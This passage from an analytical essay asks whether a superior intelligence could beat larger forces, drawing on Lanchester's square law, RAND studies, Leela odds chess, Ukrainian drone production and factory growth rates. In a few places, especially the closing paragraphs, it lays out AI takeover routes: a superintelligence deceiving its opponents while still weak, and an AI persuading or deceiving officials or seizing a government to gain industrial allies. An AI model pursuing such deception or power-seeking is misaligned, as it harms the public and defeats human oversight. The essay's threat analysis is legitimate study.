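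Maven's earlier history offers no evidence that better detection alone protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017, and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. The study cannot show that the software caused the harm that occurred, because which strikes used it remains secret. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but did not identify the people inside. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the American military rejected.

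### Fast strikes and an unfinished war

American commanders are certain that AI helped. Cooper said in March that it let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that he also said people always made the final decision on a target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force officer, reports his view that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region.

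The most specific claim concerns defence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force special operations, told the Senate that AI had cut the time needed to warn aircrews of Iranian threats. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, explains that staff used to need 20 to 30 minutes to convert top-secret intelligence into a form crews were cleared to see. With AI tools it took two or three seconds. A Reaper drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers about 125 kilometres in 25 minutes, so the old warning could easily have come too late.

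This is one of the clearest benefits of speed in the war. The information already existed, and almost all of the delay came from waiting for people to process it. Conley also said he had data showing that the tool had saved many aircraft. He did not release the data, and Iranian fire had brought down only two American aircraft over Iran by then, so outsiders cannot tell how many more would have been lost without the warnings.

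Success in these tasks has not brought the war to a clear end. In June, Perry's *The Iran war ended terribly for the US* (2026) treated it as over and judged that the Iranian government had come out stronger. But in August, International Business Times' *The Forever War* (2026) described a conflict entering its sixth month and a White House divided over strategy. In late November, O'Connor reported that the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded and that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the strait.

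Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former American diplomat, thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He told O'Connor that the targeting systems are meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes will bring success. Arquilla goes further and regards the war as another failure of strategic bombing, the attempt to defeat a country mainly from the air. In his view, AI sped up the bombing but did not make the strategy succeed.

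Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, blames the war's aims more than its tools. It describes a campaign of "operational excellence" with no mechanism linking the targets to what the United States wanted to achieve. Destroying a radar helps an air force fly safely, and destroying a launcher prevents some attacks, but it is less obvious how either would make Iran's leaders give up power or reopen the strait. Striking ten times as many radars would not help planners work that out. Former officials quoted by O'Connor likewise thought the AI had mostly done the tasks it was given.

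Cooper and his critics may both be right, because they are judging the campaign by different goals. The 13,000 strikes must have considerably reduced the number of missiles, ships and headquarters that Iran could use, but after nearly nine months the campaign had not ended the threat to American forces and shipping. There is no comparable war without Maven, so nobody can say how much better or worse the United States would have done with slower targeting.

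The war fits Weisiger's warning that a state can win its battles and still fail to get the political result it wants. It is weaker evidence against the argument for superintelligence because, as far as public accounts show, people used AI to find, rank and strike targets but chose the war and its aims without it. A superior general intelligence might have proposed a different kind of pressure on Iran, predicted the blockade, or advised against attacking at all. But it would have had far less to learn from than a targeting program does. Satellite pictures can show within hours whether a missile hit a launcher, but it may take months to learn whether a government will give way, and nobody can rerun the war with a different plan.

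## How far skill can make up for numbers

The United States had far more aircraft and missiles than Iran, so that war could not show whether better thinking makes up for a smaller force. A superintelligence might well begin a conflict with fewer forces than its opponent. A model from the First World War gives a first estimate of how much better those forces would have to be to make up for being outnumbered.

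### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which two forces shoot at each other with aimed fire. Let A and B be the numbers of units still fighting on each side. Each unit of the first force destroys a enemy units a minute, and each unit of the second destroys b. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

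Multiply the first equation by a × A and the second by b × B. Both right-hand sides become −a × b × A × B, so the left-hand sides are equal too:

a × A × dA/dt = b × B × dB/dt

The left side is half the rate at which a × A² changes, and the right side is half the rate at which b × B² changes. The two quantities therefore fall in step, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

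a × A² − b × B² = constant

A force's strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. If the first force starts with greater strength, the second reaches zero first. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

Suppose 100 units face 300. For a draw, a × 100² must equal b × 300², so a must be nine times b.

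| Effectiveness of each of the 100, compared with each of the 300 | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The 300 | 283 |
| 4 times | The 300 | 224 |
| 9 times | Neither | None |
| 10 times | The 100 | 32 |
| 18 times | The 100 | 71 |

A force whose units are four times as good still loses everything and destroys only 76 of its 300 opponents.

### Where faster thinking enters

Faster decisions raise the rate of effective fire. If a unit takes d seconds to choose a target and m seconds to aim, fire and reload, and each shot destroys its target with probability h, then its effectiveness per second is

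a = h / (d + m)

If d and m are both 5 seconds, instant decisions would double a. Because the square root of 2 is about 1.41, 100 units that decide instantly could match 141 slower ones. They could match 300 through speed alone only if deciding took up at least eight-ninths of the slower side's cycle. Amdahl's law limits the gain in a, as it limits gains in the kill chain, and the numerical disadvantage a side can overcome grows only with the square root of that gain.

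Better aim can help more. Raising h, the chance that a shot hits, from 10 to 90 percent gives the whole factor of nine. But h cannot exceed 100 percent, so a machine can be at most twice as accurate as an opponent who already hits half the time.

A clever commander may also be able to avoid fighting all 300 at once. If the 100 units meet three separate groups of 100, one after another, each group uses up b × 100² of their strength. The total is b × 30,000 instead of b × 90,000, so the smaller force needs to be only three times as effective. Against nine groups of about 33, it needs no advantage in effectiveness. This is the most favourable result in the model for a superior planner. To achieve it, the planner must know where each group is and move between them faster than they can join up, and the enemy must leave them apart.

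### What the equations leave out

In Lanchester's model, every unit can see and reach every enemy, and nobody retreats, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements. If the shooters cannot see individual targets and fire into an area instead, they hit fewer units as the enemy thins out. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, without the square, so 100 units need to be only three times as effective to match 300. Concealment therefore helps the smaller side even if it doesn't improve its aim.

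Real battles fit the square law badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compared the conventional equations with records of how the forces shrank at Kursk in 1943 and Iwo Jima in 1945. The equations often predicted the losses less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. The paper's revised model fitted much better, with errors below 0.5 percent for German forces early in the battle of Kursk, compared with 7 percent for the conventional equations. A close fit to two past battles doesn't establish that the revised model could predict a new one.

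Range also matters, because a drone that can shoot from further away can hit its opponent without being shot at. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated one armed swarm defending a valuable target against another, and varied the numbers, rates of fire and weapon ranges on both sides. A fairly simple formula linked all of these to the share of attackers that survived, but it would have been hard to guess from the drones' rules. At certain swarm sizes, a small change in size made the difference between failure and success. In one of their three scenarios, better route planning changed how performance grew with the size of the swarm, so planning may sometimes be worth more than a fixed percentage. Clark and colleagues had not yet checked the simulations against real drones.

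The square law is thus a rough guide to how quickly numbers can overwhelm quality, and a poor predictor of any particular battle.

### RAND's case for cheap mass

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked what happens to war when AI makes thinking plentiful. They divided war into four contests and reasoned about how AI would affect each: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in computer networks. They present the result as a framework and a preliminary assessment, so it is closer to a structured argument than to an experiment.

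ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example based on Lanchester's square law, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters, each able to kill nine enemies for every one lost, meet 950 cheaper drones. The drones win, with about 304 surviving.

The better jets kill nine drones for each jet lost only when the numbers are equal. At 300 jets against 950 drones, they start by killing fewer than three for each jet lost, because they face so much more fire. They lose only narrowly, because the square of 950/300 is about 10, slightly more than nine. Jets that were 12 percent more effective would have won, and a better tactician might well provide that improvement.

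Price strengthens the case for the drones. RAND estimated that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If the same ratio held between the two imaginary fleets, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 of the better jets. The drone side would then have 4.7 times as many aircraft for the same money, and each jet would have to be 22 times as effective as a drone to make up for it. Robotic aircraft also need no ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, as it does missiles.

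RAND took its nine-to-one figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang, and suggested that no side is likely to do much better against a capable enemy. That judgement reflects what human engineers and pilots have achieved so far. Heron's dogfighting agent achieved about 13 to 1 against other programs, though in one-on-one fights with perfect information. A superintelligence might exceed nine to one in a real war, but under the square law even a ratio of 25 to 1 would only make up for being outnumbered five to one.

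Cheap weapons in large numbers can also help the side that starts with fewer conventional weapons. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication, that large numbers of expendable drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. The contest then depends on which side can make more drones.

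### Hiding from a better mind

RAND's researchers think that AI may help armies hide as much as it helps find them. AI can read satellite pictures faster than any staff, but the researchers also describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal real forces to confuse the enemy further. An earlier article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that an army could also put signs of forgery into its genuine messages, so that an enemy's software never learned to tell real from fake.

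Decoys work by reducing the share of an enemy's targets that are real. Suppose an army has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy's software flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys. It flags 18 of each, so half of its targets are real. If the army sets out 1,980 decoys instead, the software flags 198 of them along with the 18 launchers, and only 8 percent of its targets are real. To get back to half, the software would have to flag only about 1 percent of the decoys. Whether the army can keep adding decoys depends on how much a convincing one costs compared with the missile that destroys it.

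ScienceBlog also reports RAND's point that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve the problem quickly in every case. This is less of a barrier than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to such problems and a commander seldom needs a perfect one. The researchers' stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. But a superintelligence could also deceive its opponents, and would most need to do so while it still had few weapons to lose.

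RAND expects "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, to survive rather than give way to one highly intelligent machine directing every unit from the centre. This is because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and an enemy will try to jam the link between them. On computer networks, RAND's researchers hope that AI will favour defenders by writing code with fewer flaws.

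### Chess without a queen

Nobody can measure how much a superior mind gains in a real war against a larger army, but chess players have measured something similar in games at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play such games against people, partly by having them practise against Maia, a program that imitates human players. By December 2025 these versions had played over a million games online.

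*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela started without its queen, lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and lost 14–2 when it started without a knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who reported the results, runs the matches on his home computers. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes slower games against 19 club players and masters, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a version that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights.

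| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Very short ("bullet") | 50% |
| Queen, opponent without a knight | Masters and grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes | Over 86% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
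| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes ("blitz") | 88% |

Leela moved quickly in every match, so the difference between the fast and slow results mainly reflects how much the humans gained from thinking longer. The slower limit gives a person 24 times as long over a 60-move game. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, but at 2321 in the slow games. Some of this drop reflects how much better people play slow chess in general, which Kaufman puts at about 500 points. He estimates that at the slow speed an international master, the rank below grandmaster, would score evenly against Leela without a rook, and a strong grandmaster would score evenly against it without a knight.

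Even one extra second a move helped the humans. A win took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra time added up to over a minute. When Kaufman added the second to the three-minute games, Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight challenge fell by over 100 points, although the humans had also gained experience by then. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at this speed, then won 20–14, the only player to come out ahead.

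In the Jerusalem games that Leela started without a rook, everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by a chess program, and some players lost with 92 percent. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes, and the winners countered this by simplifying them. In a discussion below *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela in about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one. Superior thinking is less of an advantage when there are fewer options to consider, and a defender with more material can sometimes reduce those options.

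The online scores probably overstate Leela's strength, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out. People who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder version. Leela's quick moves can also lead players to play too fast.

Odds chess shows that a large advantage in skill can overcome a disadvantage that looks hopeless, though the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Under the usual scoring, a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, and each side starts with 39 points, excluding the king. Leela without a queen has 30, so its opponent leads by 1.3 to 1. To face odds of three to one, as the 100 units do against 300, Leela would have to give up its queen, both rooks, both bishops and a pawn.

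Other differences from war favour Leela. A player who traps the king wins at once, however many pieces the other side has left, while few armies collapse when they lose one headquarters. Both players see the whole board. The rules forbid the human to use a chess program, though a real army would certainly use one, and Leela could lose a hundred thousand practice games without harm. But some differences would help the machine in war. Chess players take turns, whereas the faster side in a war can sometimes act twice before its opponent acts once. The machine can also invent weapons instead of playing with a fixed set of pieces.

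### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine has become the largest test of cheap weapons used in large numbers, and of how long a clever device keeps its advantage. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) reports that most of the drones there in 2024 were remotely piloted. Such a drone is useless when its radio link fails, so both sides turned to jamming.

One answer to jamming is a small program on the drone. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video. If jamming then cuts the link, the program finds the same shape in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre until impact. It only has to work for the last few hundred metres. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes this sort of guidance from letting a machine select its own targets, since a person has already chosen the target.

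Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that guidance software that removed the need for a constant link raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a million drones would score 750,000 hits with the software and 150,000 without it, so an army without it would need five million drones to get the same result. Narrow software can therefore be worth as much as a fivefold increase in production, which strongly supports the idea that skill can replace numbers. But after such a gain, a more intelligent system could add little, since even perfect guidance would only raise the hits from 750,000 to a million, a further gain of one-third.

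The other answer to jamming, which used no AI, was to connect the drone to its pilot by a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight, leaving no radio link to jam. Russian units began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine was producing its own in quantity by the following year. Soldiers respond to both kinds of drone with nets over roads and trenches, which stop a drone however it is steered. According to accounts from the front, a counter to a new device usually appears within a few weeks or months. Weisiger expects an AGI to face the same pattern of innovation and counter-innovation.

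By mid-2026 Ukraine was making about four million drones a year, or some 11,000 a day, while the US Army was acquiring about 50,000 a year. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the effect of such numbers partly with Lanchester's laws and partly with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval analyst. Hughes's equations describe weapons that arrive in a burst and that a defender can shoot down. If a defence can stop 50 drones in one attack, an attacker who sends 100 gets 50 through. If a cleverer program allocated the same interceptors well enough to stop 60, the attacker could cancel that improvement by sending ten more drones. Ukraine's factories make ten drones in less than a minute and a half, counting drones of every kind.

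### Thinking, testing or manufacture

What a side needs to change determines which step slows it most in this race. The table lists invented but plausible times for responding to a new enemy measure.

| | New guidance software | New type of drone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10 days | 20 days |
| Testing | 10 days | 20 days |
| Manufacture and delivery | 1 day | 60 days |
| Total | 21 days | 100 days |
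| Total with instant thought | 11 days | 80 days |

If thinking took no time, the wait for software would fall by almost half and the wait for hardware by a fifth. A superior intelligence would therefore prefer software solutions where they existed, but it would still have to wait for testing.

Good data can shorten testing. The updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models. A country at war collects thousands of real results a day that a laboratory has to simulate. A superintelligence without access to a front line would lack this data, and its simulations would be only as accurate as its guesses about the enemy's jammers.

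Slow institutions may also limit what skill can achieve. The United States has an economy more than a hundred times the size of Ukraine's, and these drones need no special technology, yet its army buys about one for every 80 that Ukraine makes. Being at war explains much of the gap, but not all of it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that America's gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that shortages have pushed its adversaries towards more lethal choices. A superintelligence that advised the Pentagon would face the same delays, though one that ran its own factories might avoid them.

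### Changing the material balance

Those who expect a superintelligence to win would say that it could overcome an initial disadvantage in numbers by designing better weapons, building factories or acquiring allies.

Better designs help most when they lower the price of each unit. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling each unit's effectiveness doubles a force's strength, while halving the price quadruples it, because the same budget buys twice as many units. A superintelligence that accepted this law might therefore use much of its skill to make ordinary drones cheaper, and its army would come to resemble the one RAND recommends.

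Factories take longer to expand. American industry built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled roughly once a year in an emergency. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks might eventually follow, but none exist, and the estimate rests partly on comparisons with living things.

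If output doubles every T months and the enemy produces K times as much at the start, the time needed to catch up is

t = T × log₂(K)

| Enemy's output at the start | Doubling every year | Every 3 months | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2 years | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 100 times as much | 6.6 years | 20 months | 13 weeks |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 years | 2.5 years | 20 weeks |

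The calculation assumes that the enemy's output stays constant and that nobody bombs the new factories. An enemy that used AI to double production at the same rate would keep its lead. Factories are also hard to hide while they grow, because they need power lines, ore and trucks, and a machine building them in secret cannot build them very fast.

Allies could save most of this time. An AI that started with a few rented workshops might be in the bottom row of the table, or below it. One that worked for a large industrial country, or had gained control of its government, would start in the top row or already be ahead. Persuading or deceiving a few hundred officials could help the AI more than ten years of building at wartime speed, unless other governments noticed in time and joined the opposing side.
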